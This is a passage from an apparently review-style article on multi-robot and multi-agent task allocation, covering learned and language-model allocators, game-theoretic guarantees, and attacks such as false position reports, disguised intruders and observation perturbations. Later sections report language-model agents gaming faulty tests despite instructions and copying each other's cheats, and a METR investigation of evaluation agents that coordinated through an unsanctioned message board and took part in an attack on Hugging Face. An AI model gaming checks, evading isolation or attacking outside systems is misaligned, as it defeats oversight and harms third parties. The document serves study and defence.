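where $t$ is the mission's length and $r_\alpha$ and $r_\beta$ set the size of the penalties. For most tasks, $w_j$ is the ratio of the capabilities sent to the capabilities needed, so sending too many boats lowers the reward. For transport tasks it is 1.

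Lin and colleagues run the same mission several times and compare each run's reward with the average, which they use as a baseline instead of a critic. If the average is −100 and one run's reward is −90, the algorithm makes every choice in that run slightly more likely. Some of those choices were probably bad, but their effects tend to cancel out over thousands of runs.

The policy was trained on 5,000 missions with 12 to 30 boats and 75 to 150 tasks, then tested on larger ones. The table shows the average number of time steps, over 100 missions per row, until all tasks were finished and all boats were back at base. Half the tasks were to gather information.

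| Boats / tasks | Learned policy | CBBA | Greedy, each boat alone | Greedy, central planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 100 | 94.7 | 116.7 | 109.0 | 119.5 |
| 48 / 200 | 82.1 | 105.8 | 94.9 | 96.4 |
| 70 / 400 | 109.3 | 134.9 | 122.7 | 121.3 |
| 100 / 400 | 87.3 | 105.3 | 93.6 | 91.4 |

Only the first row lies within the training range. The learned policy was 19 percent faster than CBBA in that row and 17 percent faster with 100 boats, but its lead over the best of the other methods fell from 13 percent to 5 percent. Times varied by about 25 steps between missions, so the 5 percent lead could be due to chance.

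The comparison also favors the learned policy because its training included simulated storms, while the other methods calculated travel times as if the water were calm. CBBA was further handicapped because it needs several rounds of messages, and storms blocked many of them. Even the greedy rule, in which each boat chooses alone, beat CBBA in all 18 settings that Lin and colleagues tested. Much of CBBA's deficit may therefore come from its need to communicate, and the experiment can't show how it would perform with storm-adjusted travel times.

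### Guarantees lost, and hybrids that keep some

Lin and colleagues' boats have no step that settles conflicts, so two boats that miss each other's messages may both head for the same one-boat task. The reward discourages this, but no rule prevents it. The method also has no guarantee like CBBA's 50 percent or the sequential auction's factor of two, so a good average over 100 missions does not limit how badly the next one could go.

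Hybrid designs learn the scores but use a conventional procedure for the final assignment. In CommHG, a separate resolver prevents two robots from owning the same task, and a fixed routine assigns the first targets. Yuan and colleagues assume this arbitration, so their results don't show what happens when the resolver loses contact with a robot.

Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues (2026), in *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems*, keep CBBA's exchange of bids and replace only the bidding formula with a learned network. They trained the network on 1,000 random worlds with 5 robots and 10 to 20 tasks. The reward measured improvements in travel distance, number of tasks covered and agreement with an exact solver's plan. The robots don't need the solver after training.

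One version used an additive network, which calculates a separate contribution to the bid from each feature of a task. Its median result was about 90 percent of optimal with 5 robots and 87 percent with 20. These figures leave out runs where the robots failed to agree within the iteration limit, which happened in 95 of 1,000 worlds with 5 robots and 7 of 1,000 with 20. A second version, with a memory of earlier rounds, always reached agreement. It beat CBBA by about 5 percentage points with 5 robots but was almost level with it at 20. Both versions were slower than CBBA, which needed 6 to 9 iterations in its slowest runs, compared with 11 to 13 for the network with memory and up to 21 for the additive one.

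The robots probably fail to agree because CBBA's convergence proof requires scores with diminishing returns, and Rodriguez and colleagues don't impose that condition on the network. The network also recalculates its bids every round from data that include the other robots' bids. A robot might bid 6 on a task in one round and 9 in the next, which reopens a contest that had seemed settled. Capping the bids wouldn't automatically solve this, because the cap also relies on consistent scores. The 50 percent guarantee no longer holds either, even in runs where the robots agree.

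### Goals and situations missing from training

As with a hand-written score, a designer can leave something important out of the reward. Lin and colleagues' reward doesn't include energy, which they leave for future work. If a longer detour saved the team one time step, training would favor it, even if the boat returned with an almost empty battery. The reward also gives every unfinished task the same penalty. In a mission with time for either one urgent delivery or two routine inspections, the policy would get a higher reward by skipping the delivery. CommHG's reward avoids this problem by weighting each task by a value, which someone still has to choose.

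Policies can also fail on teams and maps unlike those in training. Rodriguez and colleagues' network with memory lost its advantage as the team grew from 5 robots to 20, while Lin and colleagues' policy kept most of its lead over CBBA on teams more than three times as large as any in training. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which design choice explains their different results. Lin and colleagues did rescale all maps to the same coordinates, which removes one source of unfamiliar input.

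More complex networks don't reliably help. Rodriguez and colleagues tried a set transformer, an attention network of the kind common in recent routing research, but it failed to learn a useful policy. A network combining a transformer with memory reached about 87 percent of optimal, then fell to about 73 percent as training continued.

### Language models as allocators

A large language model can divide work without training on the task, because an operator can describe the robots and jobs in words, but general knowledge is a poor substitute for local information. In *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025), robots that knew different parts of a building had to fetch objects. Using only common sense about where things are usually kept, GPT-4 allocated the work correctly in 26 of 50 trials, compared with 28 for random allocation.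 It was correct in 47 when the prompt included each robot's learned estimates of which rooms held which objects. Most of the remaining errors occurred when a task involved a single object and the robots' knowledge differed little.

Checking the model's output also helps. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) found that plain prompting led to inconsistent plans and commands that the simulator couldn't execute. Validation at each stage, with retries, eliminated the execution failures. The full system succeeded in 76 percent of cases, compared with 73 and 77 percent for two allocators trained by reinforcement learning. Such checks don't remove all allocation errors, because a valid command can still send the wrong robot.

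*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can track a changing mission while directing up to three robots. This is centralized allocation, but a decentralized agent also has to remember what it promised and what it has interrupted. Qwen3-4B, a small model fine-tuned on examples of correct decisions, completed 68 percent of undisturbed single-robot missions but only 11 percent of multi-robot ones. The much larger GPT-6.1 Sol completed about 74 percent of both.

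Interruptions caused particular trouble. The small model wrongly reassigned or canceled robots in 22 of 27 interruption decisions and completed none of the 12 suspended jobs it should have resumed. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such reassignment errors but completed only 12 of 21 suspended jobs.

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, compared three ways to organize a team of language models. Four simulated defenders tried to keep two or four intruders out of a region for 40 seconds, and each intruder also had a language model. In the commander team, one model assigned every defender's task. In the consensus team, each defender calculated bids with a formula, its model adjusted them using preset options, and the CBAA auction chose the winners. The independent team used the same models and bids without the auction.

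Across four network conditions without false reports, intruders got through in 15 percent of runs against the consensus team, 29 percent against the independent team and 32 percent against the commander. The consensus and independent teams differed only in the auction, so the consensus team's advantage came from settling conflicts, not from better reasoning. On a perfect network, at least two independent defenders had the same task in 68 percent of checks, while the consensus team had no duplicates in 2,035 checks. With a short radio range, the consensus team had duplicates in 27 percent of checks, but intruders got through no more often. The commander also rarely duplicated work, but it assigned defenders to scout for intruders in only 16 of 39,077 cases.

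Ullah and colleagues then gave the consensus team's models more control over the bids, letting them set the weights in the formula and cancel the pursuit of an intruder. With a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of runs with a breach rose from 15 to 53 percent. The model gave too little weight to scouting and to covering the defensive stations, and intruders went unseen for longer. GPT-6.1 Sol did far better with the same control, but it stopped intruders no more often than Flash-Lite did when Flash-Lite was limited to preset options. All these runs used the same auction, which could not correct bids that undervalued searching.

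The simulation paused while the models answered. The defenders made a new decision every simulated second, but a typical answer took 2 seconds from the cheap model and 5.7 seconds from GPT-6.1 Sol. A real team could not pause, so it would have to act on outdated answers.

Software agents can also bid for parts of a larger job. A language model's stated confidence is a poor bid, because an overconfident model can outbid a more reliable one. *Agora* (2026) therefore adjusts each agent's confidence to match its measured competence before the auction. This works less well on unfamiliar subtasks, so the system may have to default to the strongest agent or require a larger margin before giving the work to another agent.

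A market can fail even with accurate estimates. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found that sequential auctions among self-interested agents failed without competition. With some competition, agents learned to shade their bids for profit, but the market could still complete its tasks.

### Attacks on allocation

Ullah and colleagues also tested two attacks on their language-model teams. In the first, an attacker controlled one defender and could change the position it reported for an intruder, but had no access to the models or their instructions. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 runs. In the commander's team, the number of runs with a breach rose from 15 to 22 out of 60, an increase of 12 percentage points. The increase was 5 points for the consensus team and 3 for the independent team. All three confidence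 intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish how much harm the false reports did. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, the number of runs with a breach fell from 8 to 4. The drop is probably due to chance, but it gives no sign of harm.

The second attack did much more harm and required no access to the team. The models received a picture of every flying object so that they could ignore birds and civilian drones. Ullah and colleagues replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of real drones built from preserved birds. Over five runs, the consensus team that gave GPT-6.1 Sol full control over its bids destroyed all 20 intruders without the disguise and 4 with it. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, the number destroyed fell from 14 to 2. The models also received each object's speed, and many intruders flew faster than any bird in the simulation.

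A one-sentence warning, "Some red intruders may be disguised as birds," raised both totals to 14. It helped the cheap model little, and that model's commander still left 42 percent of disguised intruders unassigned. The warning also depends on someone anticipating the disguise. The experiment was small and used reference photographs instead of camera images, but it shows how a recognition error becomes an allocation error. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also describes how perception errors lead to flawed reasoning and unsafe plans.

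Attackers can also choose the tasks. *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024) warns that adding a few customers in certain places can make a learned route planner produce very bad routes. A central operator uses the planner, but a robot with several targets has to solve much the same routing problem. The altered problem is still valid, so a filter for malformed or impossible requests won't catch it. Ordinary orders could have the same effect by accident.

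### Attacks on other cooperative tasks

In most experiments on teams with learned policies, the attacked policies control movement or combat, and the results don't apply directly to allocation. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied agents that learn both what to tell each other and how to act. The attacker knows the whole system and can slightly alter messages to one agent. It calculates how sensitive the agent's decision is to each message and changes the most influential ones.

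A well-trained agent may have several equally good options, so changing its decision doesn't necessarily do harm. One version of the attack therefore pushes the agent toward the action it rates worst. In navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks, choosing messages this way almost always did at least as much damage as choosing them at random. The full set of techniques made attacks more effective in half of 30 scenarios. This mixed result suggests that finding the weakest message is hard even for an attacker with complete knowledge, which is a worst case.

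Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much more limited attacker, which can slightly change what agents observe but has no access to their policies, actions or rewards. In one attack, it records observations and trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others'. It then looks for small changes that make these predictions as wrong as possible, so that the agents no longer have a consistent picture of the situation. Recordings from as few as 1,000 simulation steps could be enough. In several tasks, the attack did at least as much harm as one that also needed recordings of the agents' actions.

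A second attack adds a different fixed pattern of errors to each agent's observations, without reading them. If two agents each observe four numbers, the attacker might add 0.1 to all four for the first agent, and alternately add and subtract 0.1 for the second. The two patterns are orthogonal (at right angles), so they tend to push the agents' beliefs in unrelated directions.

Andam and colleagues' 22 test tasks include robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse and agents that gather food together, both of which involve dividing up work. A learned allocator probably has the same weakness, since a robot that is mistaken about its teammates may choose a task that a teammate already has. But the policies in these tests choose individual moves, and the scores don't measure how many tasks went to two robots or to none.

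An attacker can also train an agent whose behavior makes other learned agents fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with neutral agents, which are neither teammates nor opponents of the victims. In a warehouse, such an agent might be another company's robot that gets in the way at the right moments. Signed messages and membership checks wouldn't stop it, because it doesn't need to join the team or send a message.

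### How far adversarial training helps

The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the network during training and rewards it for doing well anyway. Its limits are clearest in a related problem, predicting whether any assignment of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) attacked NeuroSAT, a network that makes this prediction. Changing 5 percent of a formula's literals, which are variables or their negations, fooled it on the overwhelming majority of problems. Adversarial training made the networks in the study more robust, but stronger changes still fooled them.

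A network that resists the attacks used in its training may still fail against new ones. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) therefore tests learned communication in combat and navigation tasks, against both attacks that follow simple rules and an attacker that learns which false messages lower the victim's reward most. A comparable test for allocation would let the attacker keep learning after the allocator's training ended, and would measure duplicated and abandoned tasks as well as the team's reward.

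## Collective outcomes that no agent was designed to pursue

A team can do badly even when every message arrives, no agent lies and every agent follows its rules. Each rule governs one agent's choice, and a rule that looks sensible for one agent can produce a poor result when the whole team follows it.

### Two robots at the richer site

Suppose two survey robots can each inspect one site. Site A is worth 10 points and site B is worth 6, and inspecting a site twice adds nothing. If each robot picks the higher-value site, both go to A, and the team earns 10 points when it could have earned 16.

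Game theorists study such cases by asking where the choices settle. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The price of anarchy (PoA) measures how bad an equilibrium can be:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\text{team score at the worst Nash equilibrium}}{\text{best possible team score}}$$

Here it is 10/16, or 0.625. For a class of problems, the price of anarchy is the lowest value any problem in the class can produce. Despite the name, a higher number is better.

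The robots chose badly because each counted the full value of A as its own, but a designer can change how robots are credited. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) analyzes two common rules. Equal share splits a site's value equally among the robots that choose it. Marginal contribution credits a robot only with the value the team would lose without it. A robot that joins a teammate at A gets 5 points under equal share and none under marginal contribution, so it prefers B under both rules.

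Yet each rule can fail on a problem that the other one solves.

| Problem | Equal share | Marginal contribution | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 10 and B is worth 4; both robots can reach both | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| A is worth 10 and both can reach it; only robot 1 can reach B, worth 9; only robot 2 can reach C, worth 1 | 19 | 11 or 19 | 19 |

In the first problem, half of A is worth more than all of B, so equal share leaves both robots at A. In the second, robot 1 may take A first under marginal contribution. Robot 2 then does C because it would add nothing at A. Robot 1 stays at A because it would lose a point by moving to B. They can reach 19 points only if both move.

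### The one-half guarantee

Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that in a large class of problems, called valid utility games, every equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best allocation. Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, use these conditions:

1. The team's score has diminishing returns and never falls when agents take on more.
2. Each agent's own score is at least its marginal contribution to the team.
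3. The agents' own scores add up to no more than the team's score.

As in the proof of CBBA's 50 percent guarantee, the team's score can at most double if every agent adds its tasks from the best allocation to the ones it already has. Here, this is because no agent at an equilibrium can earn more by switching. The first two conditions therefore limit the added value to what the agents already earn, and the third limits those earnings to the team's current score.

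Better rules can raise the guarantee for coverage problems, where a second visit to a site adds nothing. For three robots, the best rule in Paccagnan and Marden's analysis credits each robot with 3/7 of a site's value when two choose it and 2/7 when three do. This rule guarantees 64 percent of the best score, compared with 60 percent for equal share and 50 percent for marginal contribution. In very large teams, the best rule still guarantees about 63 percent, while equal share guarantees only 50 percent.

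Typical results are better than these limits. Paccagnan and Marden generated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets, with an 80 percent chance of success per vehicle. The worst equilibrium they found reached 80 percent of the best score under the optimized rule, 74 percent under equal share and 72 percent under marginal contribution. The guarantees for this case were 69, 57 and 56 percent.

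### What happens when robots can't see each other's choices

These rules work only if a robot knows what its teammates have chosen. Suppose robot 1 can do only a central task worth 10, while nine others can each do either that task or their own local task worth 9. The best total is 91. If the robots can't observe each other, they all choose the central task and earn 10 in total. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) shows that in general, when none of $n$ agents can observe the others, the guaranteed fraction of the best total falls from 1/2 to $1/n$.

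An attacker may need to block only some of the links to lower the guarantee sharply. Grimsman and colleagues sort agents into groups whose members can see each other and have the same information about everyone else. With $g$ groups, the guarantee is $1/(1+g)$. Four agents have 12 one-way links, and blocking three well-chosen ones puts each agent in its own group, which lowers the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/5. In a team of 100, blocking 99 of 9,900 links lowers it to about 1 percent.

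However, that worst case arises only under a specially constructed scoring rule. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that marginal contribution keeps the one-half guarantee on coverage tasks if at least one agent in every pair can see the other. The four-agent network still meets this condition after the attack, because each blocked link still works in the other direction. The proof covers only problems in which the agents' choices can settle.

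Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, give an algorithm for finding which communication links are needed. It starts from a good equilibrium and adds a link only where an agent would otherwise prefer a more valuable task that a teammate already has. The ten robots need only nine of their 90 links, those from robot 1 to the others.

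A planner could use this result to decide which links to protect, but removing the rest would be risky. With only those nine links, jamming robot 1's transmitter sends all nine teammates to the center, and the total falls from 91 to 10. If the nine can also see each other, only one of them goes to the center by mistake, and the total falls to 82.

Hill and colleagues propose making the robots' choices partly random. A robot picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the value it expects and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With $\tau = 2$, the ten robots average 99 percent of the best score when they can see each other and 45 percent when they can't, compared with 11 percent without randomness. Randomness helps less when robots have many nearly worthless options, because random choices then mostly land on those. Hill and colleagues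 prove that no method of setting the temperature avoids this problem in every case.

The worst cases are also fragile, because small changes in task values can remove the bad equilibrium. If each local task were worth 11 instead of 9, the robots would choose the local tasks without any communication and reach the best total. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (Seaton and Brown, 2021) shows that this fragility is a general feature of the worst cases. A team is therefore unlikely to meet the exact worst case by accident, but an attacker who can influence task values could look for it.

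### Crowding

The one-half guarantee assumes that extra work never lowers the team's score, which is false when robots get in each other's way. Suppose a robot alone in a warehouse delivers 10 parcels an hour, and each teammate on the floor costs it 2.5 percent of that rate in braking and detours. With $n$ robots, the warehouse delivers

$$10n\,\big(1 - 0.025(n-1)\big)$$

parcels an hour. Ten robots deliver about 78 and twenty deliver 105, but thirty deliver only about 83. Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan described the same pattern in 2002 for robots that collect objects and carry them home. Their model had a best group size, beyond which the whole group collected less, and simulations agreed with it.

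Each robot can look useful while the team slows down. The 25th robot delivers 4 parcels an hour but reduces the other 24 robots' combined deliveries by 6. An allocator that responds only to the growing pile of parcels may send more robots, which slows deliveries further and makes the pile grow faster. A cap on the number of robots in the area stops this feedback loop. So does a bid that includes the delay a robot causes to others, because the 25th robot's bid then reflects its marginal contribution of −2 parcels an hour.

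An attacker could start the loop by parking one robot in a doorway or by placing many false orders for the same aisle. The harm depends on the building. For example, a second door could make a blocked doorway almost harmless.

### Switching in unison

Many swarms allocate work by thresholds, a method biologists use to explain how ants divide labor. A robot takes up a task when a signal of need, such as queue length, passes a set level. The method needs little communication, but robots that have the same threshold and receive the same signal all react at once.

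Suppose twenty robots clear items from two conveyors, A and B. Each conveyor receives 10 items a minute, and each robot clears one item a minute, so ten robots at each conveyor would just keep up. Every ten minutes, all the robots compare the queues and move to the other conveyor if its queue is at least five items longer. Moving takes two minutes. All twenty start at B, which has 50 items waiting, while A has 60.

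| Time | Where the robots work next | Queue at A | Queue at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 60 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | B | 0 | 150 |
| 20 minutes | A | 100 | 90 |
| 30 minutes | B | 40 | 190 |
| 40 minutes | A | 140 | 130 |

The team never stops switching, and the total backlog grows by 40 items every ten minutes. The robots move together, which creates the shortage they respond to next. The bid cycles in CBBA are similar, except that the agents exchange claims instead of traveling.

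The robots need to react at different times or to different signals. The designer can give them different thresholds, make each one switch with only a small probability, or have them take turns deciding. Paccagnan and Marden note that under their scoring rules, agents that take turns choosing their best option always reach an equilibrium after a finite number of rounds. Two robots at the same site that reconsider at the same time could instead keep leaving and returning together indefinitely.

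A false sensor reading could also set off the switching. If the queues were equally long and the robots evenly divided, a reading that overstated one queue by five items would draw all twenty robots there. The real queue at the other conveyor would then grow, and the robots could keep switching after the false reading stopped.

### Deadlock

Two robots have to move two heavy boxes, and each box needs both robots. Robot 1 goes to box A and waits for help, while robot 2 does the same at box B. If each robot stays until its box has moved, both wait forever. The allocation can still look valid, because both robots are assigned to both boxes and only the order in their schedules differs.

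Computer scientists have studied the same problem in programs that wait for each other's files or memory. In 1971, Edward Coffman and colleagues described four conditions that occur together in a deadlock: each resource has only one user at a time, users keep what they hold while they wait for more, nobody can take it from them, and the waiting forms a circle. A designer can prevent deadlock by ruling out any of the four. For example, if all robots must visit boxes in numerical order, two robots that need the same boxes go to the same one first, and the circle can't form.

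Another remedy is to limit how long each robot waits. But if both robots give up after the same time, such as one minute, they may swap places and wait at the wrong boxes again. Random limits make it likely that one robot leaves while the other is still waiting.

An attacker can stall honest robots just by promising help and never arriving. If the robots wait without a limit, each false promise can hold up one of them indefinitely. With a one-minute limit, the robot loses a minute, but it loses another each time it accepts a new false promise.

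### Cheating that spreads between language-model agents

Agents that share work also learn from it, so one agent's bad solution can become the team's usual method. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 language-model agents, counting each model session once per round. Each agent got a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated by, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

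In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. In most of these experiments, the record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't, so the system accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could arise because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid's experiments with a planted record are better evidence. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent with gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent with gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

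Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. Agents probably kept copying partly because even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test.

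Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

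The planted cheater may not explain all of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. When the networks themselves moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But when agents in another experiment solved both problems in one conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted earlier went on to cheat on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't.

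Cheating spreads through the shared record, where each cheat becomes an example for the next agent. Warnings helped most when they came early. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds. In small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent after the same warning about an accepted one. Vaid recommends hidden tests before the system accepts any work. No one has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would also help.

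These experiments also show that an attacker might need only one compromised agent with access to the shared record to supply the first example, although the networks had a faulty test that honest work couldn't pass. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread without an outside attacker. One agent found a way to get false mathematical proofs accepted, and the platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library. Other agents found the false proofs there while looking for good techniques.

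### Agents that organized themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that their main motive was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

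The agents set up a form of task allocation that nobody had assigned them. To avoid duplicated effort, one agent handed out hundreds of jobs, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

The board probably grew because each contribution made it more useful to the next agent that found it. Keeping the agents properly separated would have stopped this feedback. Giving them solvable tasks might have weakened it, since the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake. The coordinator's influence also suggests that an attacker posing as the coordinator could direct many agents at once with little effort, but METR's report concerns OpenAI's own agents and doesn't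 test this.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' reasoning and messages. The records were so large that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. The exact counts are therefore estimates, though the broad pattern is well supported.

It is less clear how much the agents influenced each other. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites agents that justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it. He also notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted agents already prone to misbehave, as well as making them worse. Vaid's planted records avoid this ambiguity because the experimenter decided which agents saw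 a cheat.

### Whether "emergent" names a separate kind of failure

Researchers often call such results emergent because they appear in the group although no member's instructions describe them. Anderson treats them as a distinct safety problem, since a group can lack a safety property that all its members have. In his example, hackers divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking jobs for separate AI agents. The agents did those jobs, and monitoring for harmful requests failed to detect the campaign.

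The opposing view is that these outcomes come from ordinary design errors that show up only when many agents interact. The evidence on causes mostly supports it. The robots at the richer site had a bad scoring rule, the conveyor robots had identical thresholds, and the robots at the boxes had no time limit. Vaid traced the first cheats in teams to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Much of the apparent team effect didn't require a team, since 30 of 68 single agents with an empty record cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

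Still, testing one agent alone would have missed most of these errors. A single robot that goes to the more valuable site, or waits for a partner, is doing what its designer wanted. The errors come from how the rules combine, so a tester has to run several agents together or analyze them as a group. Calling a failure emergent can help by prompting such tests, but it is misleading if it implies that nobody could have foreseen the result. A designer could have predicted the jam in the warehouse and the growing queues at the conveyors with simple arithmetic.

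Language-model agents are harder to predict. Vaid expected agents to copy cheats because the record marked them as accepted. That label had a large effect, but most agents also copied cheats marked as rejected. No formula for the agents' behavior would have predicted that result, so finding it took an experiment with a group.

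## Agents that report false positions and leave tasks undone

A system that sends the nearest free vehicle to each job depends on the vehicles' own reports of where they are. A compromised vehicle can falsely report that it is already at the pickup point. No other vehicle can be closer, so the compromised vehicle wins the job and then never shows up. Until the deadline passes, the allocation looks correct because every job has exactly one owner and the planned driving is as short as possible.

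An agent that reports a false position and leaves its task undone does similar harm to a robot that bids zero and does nothing, but it falsifies the data the system uses to calculate costs. Checking its bid against its reported position wouldn't expose the lie. An honest vehicle that receives faked satellite signals can send the same false report, although it would still try to do the task.

Roee Francos, Daniel Garces, Stephanie Gil and colleagues at Harvard University examined this attack and a milder one in three studies. In all three, a central dispatcher collects the reports and assigns the jobs, so the results may not apply to teams whose members bid among themselves.

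### Slow vehicles and lost time

Francos, Garces and Gil (2025) began with the milder attack in *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop*. Some vehicles accept and finish jobs but waste up to $\Delta$ minutes on the way to the pickup and up to $\Delta$ more on the way to the drop-off, like a taxi driver who takes a long break or a detour.

The test area, which the later studies also use, covers the streets within 1,500 meters of the center of San Francisco's financial district. It has 1,026 intersections and 2,300 one-way street segments, and each segment takes one minute to drive. Historical taxi records determine where the simulated passengers travel and how often they appear, about 1.02 per minute. Jobs take at most 33.9 minutes on average, and about half of that is spent driving to the passenger. Multiplying the arrival rate by the job time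 shows that passengers keep at most about 34.6 vehicles busy on average, so 35 honest vehicles are enough.

Slow vehicles add to the work. If they make up at most a share $F$ of the fleet, the queue stays bounded with

$$N \;\geq\; 34.6 + 2\Delta \times 1.02 \times F$$

vehicles. With delays of 15 minutes on each leg, that means 47 vehicles if 40 percent are slow, 53 if 60 percent are, and 59 if 80 percent are. In 12-hour simulations, a fleet of 35 that matched vehicles to requests by shortest total travel fell steadily behind at 60 and 80 percent, and the larger fleets kept up.

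Buying more vehicles works here because a slow vehicle adds a known delay but still finishes the job. A vehicle that reports a false position and never arrives leaves its task undone and also keeps that task from vehicles that would have completed it.

### Winning a job by claiming to be there

*Policy Stability for Measuring Operational Performance in Task Assignment with Time-Windows* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) simulates vehicles that lie about their positions. An attacker can report any position once a minute, never picks anyone up, and can't invent extra identities. The study tests attackers with three different levels of knowledge.

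| What attackers know | How they choose which request to claim |
|---|---|
| The open requests | Each claims the one nearest its true position, so several may claim the same one |
| Also who and where the other attackers are | They divide the open requests among themselves |
| Also where the honest vehicles are and how the dispatcher decides | They calculate which requests honest vehicles would get without them, and claim those first |

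The dispatcher follows one of three rules. Under the greedy rule, it goes through the free vehicles one at a time and gives each the nearest open request. Under instantaneous assignment, it matches as many requests as it can with the least total driving, and each vehicle keeps its request. Under instantaneous assignment with reassignment, it repeats the matching every minute for all passengers still waiting. All three rules skip a vehicle that couldn't reach the passenger before the request expires, but an attacker always passes this test because it reports that it is already at the passenger's location.

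Francos and colleagues tested the two matching rules with 35 honest vehicles and the greedy rule with 50. They chose the 50 by trial because no theory gives a number for that rule. They then added enough attackers to make up about 30, 50 or 75 percent of the fleet (15, 35 or 105 attackers for the matching rules). They ran each combination for four simulated days on 100 samples of demand.

Under attack, expired requests kept accumulating, and the harm grew with the number of attackers. Fully informed attackers generally did the most damage and uncoordinated ones the least. The attackers were added to a fleet of honest vehicles that could have handled the demand alone, so the harm came from the jobs the attackers captured and the trips they disrupted, not from a shortage of working vehicles.

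Expired requests don't prove sabotage. In the main experiments, a request stayed open for the time it takes to drive between the two points farthest apart on the map. When Francos and colleagues halved that time, requests kept expiring even in a fully honest fleet.

### How reassignment helps the attacker

Reassignment is useful when vehicles report their positions truthfully. If one vehicle is 8 minutes from a passenger and another drops someone off a minute away, sending the second vehicle instead saves 7 minutes. But the same rule lets an attacker make honest vehicles turn around at any time.

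Suppose a straight two-way street takes 10 minutes to drive, with passenger A at 0 and passenger B at 10. The only honest vehicle starts at 5, and one attacker changes its claimed position every minute.

| Minute | Honest vehicle is at | Attacker claims to be at | Dispatcher sends honest vehicle to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | B | A |
| 1 | 4 | A | B |
| 2 | 5 | B | A |
| 3 | 4 | A | B |

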